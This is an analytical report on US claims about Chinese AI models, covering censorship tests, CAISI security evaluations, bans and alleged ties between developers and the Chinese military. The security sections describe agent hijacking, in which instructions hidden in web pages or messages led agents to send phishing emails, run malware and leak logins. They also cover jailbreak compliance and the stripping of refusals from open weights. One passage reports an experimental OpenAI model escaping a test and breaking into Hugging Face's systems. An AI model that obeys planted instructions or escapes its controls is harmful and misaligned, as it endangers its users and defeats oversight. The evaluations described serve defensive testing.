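None of this applies to open weights that people run on their own machines, because a file of numbers cannot contact a server by itself. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. The company told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved US-based providers, which keep the data separate, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. If that is right, a guest's complaint goes to Airbnb and its provider but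 not to Alibaba.

John Moolenaar, the House committee's chairman, replied that risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure. That is true of censorship and some security flaws. Data could also be at risk in one situation, when a company gives a model access to its email and the internet and an attacker tricks the model into sending files out. But the attacker could be anyone, and evidence for this risk has to come from tests of the model, not from the code in DeepSeek's login page.

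DHS did not distinguish between DeepSeek's app and its models. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the department warned that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, and cited research that had found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app. Those flaws are a good reason to delete the app, but they are very weak evidence of flaws in the model weights, which a different team may have produced and which anyone can use without the app.

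### Where the 85 per cent figure comes from

The House committee's claim that 85 per cent of answers on sensitive topics are altered or suppressed appears to come from a test by Ian Webster, co-founder of the AI security company Promptfoo. The percentage, subject and model all match.

For *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, Webster wrote questions on topics that China was likely to censor, such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping, then used software to generate more like them. This produced 1,360 prompts, about 20 for each topic. Webster sent them to DeepSeek's R1 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models.

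R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. Webster noticed that on forbidden subjects it skipped this step and gave a stock nationalistic statement, so the test counted every reply without reasoning as a refusal. This gave 1,156 refusals, or 85 per cent. Webster says most of the remaining prompts were not specific enough to China to trigger the stock reply.

The result is good evidence that DeepSeek had trained R1 to block certain subjects, but it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would encounter the blocking, because Webster chose prompts that were likely to be blocked. Some were also unusual, such as a request for ways around local media restrictions to broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei. An American model might not readily answer a few of these either, but Webster did not test one in the article and promised a comparison later.

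Outlets that repeated the 85 per cent figure often dropped the qualification about sensitive topics. The Federalist's *AI Company DeepSeek Funnels American User Data to Red China* (2025) quoted the committee's sentence with the qualification intact, but Taipei Times wrote of "up to 85 percent of responses". The Tribune's *US House Committee finds 85% of DeepSeek AI chatbot replies filtered* credited Taipei Times and applied the figure to the chatbot's replies in general. Taiwan News reported the figure as more than 85 per cent of "Taiwan-related content", although Taiwan was one of several dozen topics in Webster's set.

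A later academic audit, *Characterizing censorship in DeepSeek*, concludes that DeepSeek can respond to the vast majority of politically sensitive prompts and that explicit refusals and blank replies are relatively rare. The researchers compared the model's written reasoning with its final answer on 646 prompts and found that sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was omitted or softened in the answer. The audit's apparent disagreement with Webster is probably due in part to different definitions of a refusal. When R1 answers a question about Taipei with a paragraph on China's sacred territory, Webster counts a refusal, while another researcher could count a response with heavy political bias. The website SpeechMap.ai used an intermediate category for this or a similar reason. Its test of several Chinese models, described in China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall*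 (2025), classified each reply as complete, evasive or a denial.

### Political bias in other tests and other models

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation measured how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. It found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. The question set had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS.

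The underlying rates were low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with such claims in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. These figures are compatible with Webster's 85 per cent, because a model can refuse most questions about Tiananmen without asserting falsehoods.

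Other studies also found a gap between English and Chinese. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, took 1,200 Chinese-language news stories, removed the names, dates and places, and turned them into general questions. They asked R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high each question in English, simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan). R1's answers contained the most propaganda in simplified Chinese, less in traditional Chinese and almost none in English.

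The method has some weaknesses. One OpenAI model wrote and translated the questions and another graded the answers, with about 80 per cent accuracy in a pilot, although one of the two models being compared was also from OpenAI. The threshold for labelling an answer "propaganda" was also low, since a faint trace on any one of five measures was enough. But neither problem would easily explain why the same model scored so differently from one language to another.

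CAISI found the same pattern at a second company. When it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI notes that this matched DeepSeek's R1-0528 in Chinese, which was the most censored Chinese model it had tested. (The centre had enlarged its question set, so the 26 per cent is not comparable with the earlier 12.)

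Broader tests had similar results. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes a Swedish-funded study of models from ten companies, including Chinese models and new ones built on them. The researchers found traces of what they call Chinese information guidance in every model, and in languages from Russian to Hindi. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, three Chinese chatbots gave nearly identical praise to China's "whole-process people's democracy" however the testers phrased the question. The bias can extend beyond Chinese politics. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Distorts Perceptions* found that DeepSeek described Estonia's return to independence in 1991 fairly neutrally, but became more ideological and evasive as the questions turned to more recent events.

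Of the three claims, censorship best supports a general statement about Chinese developers, because Chinese law imposes content rules on all of them and testers have found censorship in several companies' models. How much it matters depends on the use. It is a serious problem for a student in Malaysia who asks about Xinjiang in Chinese, but probably no problem for an English-speaking guest who asks Airbnb's agent for a refund.

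A November 2025 study by the security firm CrowdStrike complicates that reassurance. It suggests that DeepSeek's models write more flawed code when a prompt mentions something Beijing considers sensitive, particularly persecuted minorities. If so, censorship training can affect work unrelated to politics. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025), a think tank that takes a hard line on China, introduced the result by saying that China's top AI models "don't simply follow the Communist Party line — they act on it". But CrowdStrike's finding was only about DeepSeek. "Act on it" also suggests intent, while the pattern could be an accidental side effect of training a model to treat certain words as problematic.

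### CAISI's security test of DeepSeek

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation was the first comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models by a US government agency, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, 13 of which measured performance. The two best-known results concern security.

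One claim is about agent hijacking. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. A hijacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a message or a web page, hoping the agent will obey them instead of its user. In CAISI's tests, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

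The other result is about jailbreaking, or wording a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

Hijacking harms the person who uses the model, so an agency can protect itself by choosing a safer one. Jailbreaking helps a criminal attack someone else, and removing the model from government offices does not prevent this because the criminal can still download the weights. In November 2026, for example, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the CCP cited public reports that someone had breached several large South Korean banks with a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

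NIST gives the 12-fold ratio in its summary without the two rates behind it. The ratio could mean 60 per cent against 5, or 6 per cent against 0.5, and a buyer would react very differently to each. NIST gives both rates for the jailbreak result, which makes that result more useful.

A harder problem is that the American models may have been tested with filters that DeepSeek's lacked. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed models hosted by their developers, who can add filters to catch bad requests. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, and someone who runs them at home gets no such filters unless they add their own. CAISI stated that in a later test it had left these filters on for the American models and added none to the Chinese ones, because that is how people would encounter them. This is a sensible way to compare products, but a less sensible way to judge how carefully each company trained its model.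 If CAISI did the same in 2025, the filters account for some of the gap.

An American open-weight model, gpt-oss, is the natural control, but the summary pools its jailbreak result with those of the other models. GPT-5 also came out more than two months after R1-0528, a long time in this field. The test included no French, Korean or older American model, so CAISI could not show whether the weakness had anything to do with China. A young company in any country might have produced the same scores if it spent little on safety. Still, a gap of 94 to 8 is too wide to dismiss, and DeepSeek's training probably contributed to it.

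CAISI's cost comparison raised a similar question. The centre reported that one American model, GPT-5-mini, cost 35 per cent less than V3.1 for comparable work. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* notes that CAISI chose a smaller model to match V3.1's performance, explained the choice, and acknowledged its limits.

The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* objects more broadly to sorting risks by country. It cites a 2026 incident in which an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model after hosted models blocked the work. A high refusal rate can therefore hinder defenders as well as attackers, because both sometimes ask for the same things.

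Like Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies applied the evaluation's findings beyond DeepSeek. He told Axios that it confirmed that "PRC models are easier to subvert" and called the situation "Huawei on steroids".

### Whether other Chinese models have the same flaws

The best evidence on security flaws is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking covers capability, censorship and adoption, but gives no hijacking or jailbreak results.

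CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and used the most effective ones against each model. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to devise new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not for as long as the closed American ones. The second test deserves less weight because it covered only one type of attack task.

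The results on misuse were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten longer tasks that involved building software exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models.

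CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2 may be more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, which included Kimi K2.6 and a DeepSeek V4 model. So DeepSeek may not be the only Chinese developer with weaker safeguards, but resistance to hijacking varies among Chinese models. A buyer who rejected GLM-5.2 because of the 2025 result would have been relying on a test of another developer's product.

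Every model in this group has open weights, so people who run it themselves can remove its refusals altogether. CAISI warns that its scores measure only how easily someone could misuse a model through prompts. The two House committees estimate that stripping the safeguards from a Z.ai model costs a few thousand dollars of computing. This danger is real and grows as the models improve, but it comes from publishing the weights, so the refusals in gpt-oss or Nvidia's Nemotron can be removed too.

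### Bans and proposed bans

US restrictions on Chinese models began with DeepSeek's name and have gradually moved towards the country's.

| Measure | Status | Whom it names | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans by the Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and several states | In force, from 2025 | DeepSeek | Government devices |
| 2026 defence act, section 1532 | Law | DeepSeek and High-Flyer; also China and other countries | Pentagon systems and contracts |
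| 2026 defence act, section 6604 | Law | DeepSeek | Intelligence agencies' systems |
| DHS order 2026-01 | In force since July 2026 | DeepSeek and its affiliates | Civilian agencies, including products built on DeepSeek |
| Senate's 2027 defence bill, section 1651 | Proposed | Ten companies | Pentagon use, including derived models |
| China FIREWALL Act | Proposed | "Foreign entities of concern" | Federal agencies, including software built on the models |
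| House committees' recommendations, November 2026 | Proposed | China | Federal systems, contractors and sensitive infrastructure |
| Disclosure rule | Under discussion | China | Private companies |

The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, about a week after R1 appeared. The first bans were easy to justify because they applied to one app on government devices, and that app sent data to China.

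Section 1532 of the defence act combines the two approaches. According to Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, it mainly targets DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, but has a wider definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* reports that the section also bars the Pentagon from using AI systems from "covered nations", including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Congress therefore named the company it had evidence about and, in the same section, excluded companies it had not examined. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* records that the shorter provision for the intelligence agencies concerns only DeepSeek.

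The DHS order's scope does not match its main reason, the Chinese government's power to obtain data from companies. That reason would apply to any chatbot hosted in China, yet DHS excluded only DeepSeek. The order also covers products that other companies have built on DeepSeek's models, including those that may send nothing to China. Contractors must look for such products and report any they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The data findings cannot justify extending the order to these products. The hijacking result could, and perhaps so could DHS's concern that the models might produce biased or harmful content, which MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* mentions.

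An order that names only DeepSeek does not cover Alibaba's models, and Reuters found that a US government website was using one to help people search proposed federal regulations.

Pending proposals would close that gap. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) lists the ten companies in the Senate's defence bill: DeepSeek, Baidu, Zhipu (now Z.ai), Moonshot, 01.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi. The list omits StepFun, although the NSA, CISA and FBI had accused it and five of the ten of distillation. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced in October 2026, uses a category instead of a list.

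The two House committees want to prohibit Chinese-developed models throughout the federal government and in contractors' federal work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Their seven-month investigation looked at how Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere use the models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that the committees did not establish that this use had led to a cyberattack or a leak. The committees argue that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. That is possible, since testers cannot try every prompt. But any company's model could have an undetected flaw, and the argument gives no way to tell a safe Chinese model from an unsafe one.

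No federal measure yet stops private Americans or companies from using Chinese open weights. In July 2026 the White House reportedly preferred bans on specific models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, which also relays a *New York Times* report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions. Both companies face price competition from Chinese models. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* lists less direct options, namely sanctions, security warnings and legal liability for American companies that host the models. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a source at one leading Chinese laboratory who told Nikkei Asia that, by November, developers there feared Washington would make downloading their models illegal.

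The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed a milder step, requiring companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese AI. Under the plan Reuters describes, Airbnb would have to post a notice on its website even though it says its Chinese models run only through US-based providers. Customers would learn where the model came from but not where their data goes, which is probably what most of them would want to know.

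Derived models are the hardest case for any rule based on origin. Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model by further training a version of Kimi. The Senate bill would treat a model as restricted if its weights or training outputs derive substantially from a restricted system. The Swedish-funded study gives some support for this approach where the concern is censorship, because retraining had not removed every trace of the original. The study does not support extending the approach to concerns about user data, since a product does not send anything to Moonshot merely because its model started out as Kimi.

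## Claims that the companies serve the Chinese state and military

When the Department of Homeland Security removed DeepSeek from civilian agencies, its main reason was that the Chinese government can obtain data from companies. Other US officials go further and say that the companies already work for the state. Their argument usually has four steps:

1. Chinese law can compel any company to help the state.
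2. The Communist Party has ways of influencing a company from the inside.
3. The Chinese military wants commercial AI.
4. So the company is an arm of the state.

There is good evidence for steps 1 to 3, but they concern what the state could do and what the military would like. Step 4 is a claim about what a particular company is actually doing, so an official also needs evidence that the state has used its power over that company or that the company has helped voluntarily.

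In the House Select Committee on China's November 2025 statement *Moolenaar: Alibaba Shouldn't Have Access to U.S. Markets and Innovation*, chairman John Moolenaar argued that a Chinese company is subject to Chinese law anywhere in the world, and that Alibaba therefore "has no choice but to give up sensitive data on its customers".

Officials who say the companies serve the Chinese state and military often conflate four relations, any of which can exist without the others. The state could legally force a company to help. A company may receive subsidies or state investment. It may sell to the military. Or the military may use an open-weight model that the company published, without buying anything or even telling the company.

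### What Chinese law requires

US officials frequently cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7, as translated in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner 2017), obliges every organisation and citizen to help the state's intelligence work "according to law". Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that help. Article 28 allows detention of up to 15 days for obstructing intelligence work, or prosecution in serious cases. Article 7 also requires helpers to keep the agencies' secrets, so a company that had helped would probably not be free to say so.

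The full text of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) also sets some limits on intelligence agencies. Article 8 requires them to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations. Article 17 lets them requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, but they must return what they take and pay for any losses. Under Article 27, anyone may report an agency that exceeds its powers.

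Tanner doubts that these limits would protect a company much. The law does not define intelligence work and ties it to a concept of national security that covers almost any political, economic or social issue. It gives nobody an explicit right to refuse. A company could complain about an improper demand, perhaps only to the agency that made it, but the law provides no procedure for suspending the demand or going to court. The drafters removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must help but kept "organisations", and Tanner is unsure how much relief the change gives businesses.

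Lawyers in China disagree about what the agencies could order. When the Financial Times asked about Huawei, the law firm Zhong Lun argued that the law does not compel the company to carry out "malicious activities". Huawei's lawyers made a similar argument, that the law never mentions backdoors (hidden routes into a system). Lester Ross, a partner at WilmerHale in Beijing, called that argument "disingenuous" because it does not address the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate. Wang Congwei of the Beijing Jingshi law firm said Huawei could not refuse.

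These lawyers are partly talking about different demands. A company would find it especially hard to refuse to hand over data stored in China, which includes what people type into DeepSeek's own chatbot. The law is much less clear about orders to sabotage a product. For a model that an American company has already downloaded, only sabotage before publication matters of the two, since the developer has no user data to hand over.

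A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that Beijing will never require companies to provide data located abroad in violation of local laws, according to AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025). The law contains no such exception, and Article 10 allows the agencies to work at home and abroad.

The exact wording of Article 7 of the 2017 intelligence law may matter less than the debate suggests. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* says that the law codifies existing practice. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* agrees, and adds that the Party often places its own power above the law. On that view, repealing Article 7 would change little. The argument that the state's power over companies makes them a threat is also older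 than the law. In 2012, a congressional investigation concluded that Huawei and its competitor ZTE would have to cooperate with the Chinese government, but it did not conclude that either had breached national security. In wartime the state could ask for much more, because a separate mobilisation law lets it put the whole economy on a war footing.

Step 1 is therefore sound, at least for data. But officials cannot learn anything from it about a particular company, because Article 7 applies to restaurants as much as to Moonshot.

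### Party committees, state money and export licences

The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with three or more Party members, and Chinese company law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. Many private companies therefore have a Party committee. Some committees work closely with management, while others mostly organise study sessions and charity work. An outsider cannot tell which kind a company has just from knowing that a committee exists.

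The state has a more definite role where it holds a "golden share", a small stake, typically 1 per cent, that comes with a board seat or a veto. In 2021 a state fund took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. In 2023 a state fund took a similar stake in one of Alibaba's media subsidiaries, though this does not give the state a place on Alibaba's Qwen team. Both subsidiaries distribute news or video, so the aim was probably to supervise content.

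Ordinary state investment gives the state less control. The government-backed fund that invested in DeepSeek can vote its shares, but its stake is tiny. State money may still influence a founder who hopes for more of it or needs land, electricity or permits from the same officials. This influence is hard to measure and exists to some degree wherever governments subsidise industry.

The treatment of Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma, which Moolenaar's statement mentions, is stronger evidence of the state's power. Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Within days, the authorities halted the share offering of his payments company, Ant Group, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion. This will have warned other Chinese founders against defying the state. But it also shows that one of the country's best-known businessmen was willing to oppose officials in public,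 and that they had to punish him to get their way.

Beijing's recent plans for AI exports also suggest how the state regards these companies. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas but would not stop foreigners from using them through a website or app. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

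The draft supports step 2, because it treats the companies' technology as a national asset and gives officials some control over its export. But the ministry would have little need for such controls if the companies already did whatever the state wanted. It evidently expects some of them to export technology it would prefer to keep in the country. The United States also controls exports by private companies such as Nvidia, and few people conclude from this that those companies are part of the US government.

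### What the military buys

Some of the best evidence for step 3 comes from contract notices published by state-owned defence companies and China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analysed 343 contracts for AI-related equipment from April to November 2020. By CSET's count, these were about 1.9 per cent of the public military contracts awarded in that period.

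The researchers identified 273 suppliers, of which 166 (60.8 per cent) were private companies and another quarter were subsidiaries of state-owned enterprises. So private companies supply the military with AI, which is an aim of military-civil fusion. But most of them had fewer than 50 employees and less than $1 million in registered capital, and the one with the most contracts won only four. None of the twelve developers in this reference's opening table was among the eleven most frequent suppliers, although four of the twelve did not exist yet.

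The 60.8 per cent is the proportion of the military's AI suppliers that were private. Contract notices cannot show what proportion of private AI companies supplied the military, because they leave out every company that never bid.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a larger CSET study, covers 2,857 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. It focuses on the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that did not report any state ownership, which together won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions. The state-owned enterprises' contracts were larger, averaging about $747,000 compared with $170,000 for those companies. Most of the top suppliers had long-standing defence ties.

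McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that they almost certainly undercount the military's purchases because they could not see classified contracts. They also relied on what companies disclosed about their owners, and expect that many of the 243 have indirect ties to the state. Their definition of "AI-related" is broad and includes drones, logistics systems and virtual reality as well as language models.

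One supplier in the study, iFlytek Digital, is linked to iFlytek, one of the twelve developers. It won 20 contracts, more than any other supplier without declared state ownership, including contracts for a speech-processing and translation system and a decision-support system. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but the new owners included iFlytek executives. Although iFlytek itself did not formally win these contracts, the two companies seem to have stayed close, and this is the clearest public evidence of military sales connected to any of the twelve.

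The drone maker Sichuan Tengden is an example of military-civil fusion working as planned. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two regional governments invested heavily. Tengden then sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Such a company can fairly be called a defence contractor, whoever owns it. Nobody has published comparable evidence about DeepSeek.

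Only five of the 338 suppliers have their headquarters in Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, so these suppliers do not appear to be concentrated around Hangzhou, the provincial capital. However, one of the five could be Alibaba or DeepSeek, and a supplier elsewhere could have installed their models.

Some commentators have drawn conclusions that the study does not support. McFaul and colleagues report that most of the private suppliers and research institutions are not under US sanctions. From this, Defense One (2025) concluded that "China is working to trick consumers around the world" into buying products that strengthen its military. But a company's sanctions status depends on US government decisions and has no bearing on whether the company deceived its customers. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion policy caused the trends they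 found. They recommend an evidence-based approach that would block the PLA's access to advanced technology while allowing harmless collaboration to continue.

### The allegations against DeepSeek and Alibaba

In June 2025 an anonymous senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official also said that DeepSeek shares user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*.

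This is a much stronger claim than one about what the law permits. The official said that DeepSeek's support "goes above and beyond open-source access", meaning that the company did more than release models the military could download. The official said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions, and that the company appears more than 150 times in procurement records for the PLA and related organisations. Reuters could not verify the records, and DeepSeek did not respond to questions about its privacy practices.

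The 150 mentions are limited evidence that DeepSeek sold anything, because the count would include notices in which a computer dealer offers to install DeepSeek's free model as well as notices that name DeepSeek as the winning bidder. The official may have had better evidence in classified files. A year later, an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which suggests that officials in several departments found the case against it persuasive, though they could approve the listing without finding that DeepSeek had helped the military.

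In a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Moolenaar also accused an American company, Nvidia, of giving DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). If later military use were enough to make a developer an arm of the Chinese state, it would be hard to explain why the same reasoning did not apply to Nvidia.

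The main allegation against Alibaba comes from a White House memo that the Financial Times described in November 2025. According to AFP's account, the memo claimed that Alibaba provides technical support for Chinese military operations against American targets, and gives customer data such as IP addresses and payment records to the authorities and the PLA. The Financial Times could not verify the claims independently. The memo gave no details of the alleged targets, according to Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025).

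Alibaba called the claims "completely false" and described the memo as a "malicious PR operation" by someone who wanted to undermine President Trump's trade deal with China. Both the denial and the memo are weak evidence. The intelligence law's secrecy rule might have required Alibaba to deny the claims even if they were accurate, and the memo is unverified and does not identify a target. Two days later, the House committee nevertheless described the newspaper's story as "detailing how Alibaba works with China's military".

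According to the committee's statement, Alibaba also tells the PLA about software flaws that it can use in cyberattacks. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. That December, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud over a serious flaw in Log4j, which is used worldwide. The company's engineers had followed normal international practice by reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers, but the company had not promptly told the ministry. The suspension showed that the state wants early knowledge of such flaws, and it gave Alibaba strong reason to comply from then on.

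Trivium China (2025), a consultancy, asked whether Washington was looking for a reason to act against open-source developers such as Alibaba, whose Qwen models several large American technology companies had adopted. That is a fair question about timing, but the memo's claims may be right even if officials had a commercial motive. It is more telling that when the Pentagon put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies seven months later, it cited the company's affiliation with a civilian ministry. The Pentagon may have had secret evidence for the memo's claims and preferred a reason it could defend in public.

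### Military use without a sale

Public evidence that the Chinese military uses Chinese models is much stronger than evidence that their developers sell to it. In October 2025 Reuters reported on hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Several procurement documents named DeepSeek and one named Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Decoder's *Reuters: Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research*. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, and said the same task would take a conventional planning team 48 hours.

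In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek published R1, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's technology, according to HotNews.ro's *Câini roboți și roiuri de drone cu inteligență artificială*. Norinco could have downloaded the weights like anyone else, so the vehicle does not show that the two companies worked together. Reuters also cautioned that it could not establish whether all the products in the documents had been built, and that a patent does not necessarily describe working technology.

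Chinese military researchers have used American models in the same way. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described ChatBIT, an intelligence tool that six researchers had built on an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama. The researchers came from three institutions, two of which belonged to the PLA's main research academy. Meta's terms forbid military use, and the company called any use by the PLA unauthorised, but it had few ways to prevent such use.

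In July 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. This time the researchers had also used American models whose weights are not public. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* gives the fullest account. Researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyberwarfare unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise military source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media.

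Nobody concludes from these papers that OpenAI or Anthropic serves the PLA, and Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China. The same standard should apply to DeepSeek when the only evidence is that a military laboratory used its model.

Unlike Meta, a Chinese developer would be taking a serious risk by objecting in public. It might also help with installation if the military asked, and outsiders would probably never find out. This is a good reason to look for evidence of such help, but the downloads themselves are not that evidence.

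The military may not need the developers' help. The researchers in the cyberwarfare unit wrote that outside companies' models were unsuitable for handling classified information, so they trained their own. According to NDTV, central and local governments subsidise work on smaller models that can run on drones and satellites. A military laboratory with a downloaded model and some public money can do much of this work on its own. Because the PLA can use downloaded models, putting DeepSeek on a US list would not take the company's published models away from it.

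The table compares the developers on all four relations. "Not examined" means the studies and news reports discussed above do not address the point, so a tie may or may not exist.

| Developer | Compellable | State money | Sales or services to the military | Military use without a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes | Government-backed fund holds at most 0.3% | Alleged by a US official; unverified | Probable; papers, procurement documents and a Norinco vehicle |
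| Alibaba | Yes | State fund took about 1% of a media subsidiary | Alleged in a White House memo; denied and unverified | Possible; one procurement document names Qwen |
| iFlytek | Yes | Not examined | 20 contracts won by a former subsidiary | Not examined |
| Huawei | Yes | Not examined | Military bodies seek and use its chips; sellers unclear | Not examined |
| ByteDance | Yes | State fund took 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary | Not examined | Not examined |
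| Moonshot AI, StepFun | Yes | State-backed investors | Not examined | Not examined |
| Z.ai, MiniMax, Baidu, Tencent, SenseTime | Yes | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

The column about the law is the only one with the same entry for every company. Officials who say that "Chinese AI companies" serve the military are usually combining this point about the law with evidence about DeepSeek, Alibaba or iFlytek.

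### Whether risk is enough

Defenders of a broad policy reply that a security agency should not need proof, as a court does, because its job is to prevent harm rather than punish past acts. If the agency waited for evidence that a supplier had sabotaged the phone network, they argue, it would act too late.

Australia used a test of this kind for its 5G mobile networks. Tom's Hardware's *China Could Force Huawei to Hand Over Data, Say Experts* reports that the government named no supplier, but advised phone companies to avoid those "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". The government could apply this test without accusing Huawei of anything, and the test described the danger more accurately than a claim that Huawei works for Chinese intelligence would have.

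The standard in the reply is right, but a risk test still requires officials to assess how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and what would have to be given up to avoid it. The answers depend on the product as well as the country. A company that maintains a phone network can change the equipment through updates for years, and one that runs a chatbot in China keeps receiving its users' data. But a copy of Qwen on an American company's server stays the same unless that company changes it.

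With chips, the law alone creates a substantial risk. If Alibaba owns a large data centre full of advanced chips, the state could order it to make room for military work, even if the company has never helped the PLA and does not want to. American officials might never know. This argument for restricting chips does not depend on the White House memo, and it applies to every Chinese company with a large data centre. It is also a practical application of Kot's point about distinguishability.

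A test based only on the law is weak because no Chinese company can ever pass it. A developer that turned down every military customer would get the same treatment as Sichuan Tengden, so refusing would gain it nothing in Washington. Officials who rely on such a test should also say that a company could be made to help the military, not that it does. The distinction can have legal consequences, as when Xiaomi won an injunction in 2021 against the Pentagon's decision to label it a Chinese military company.

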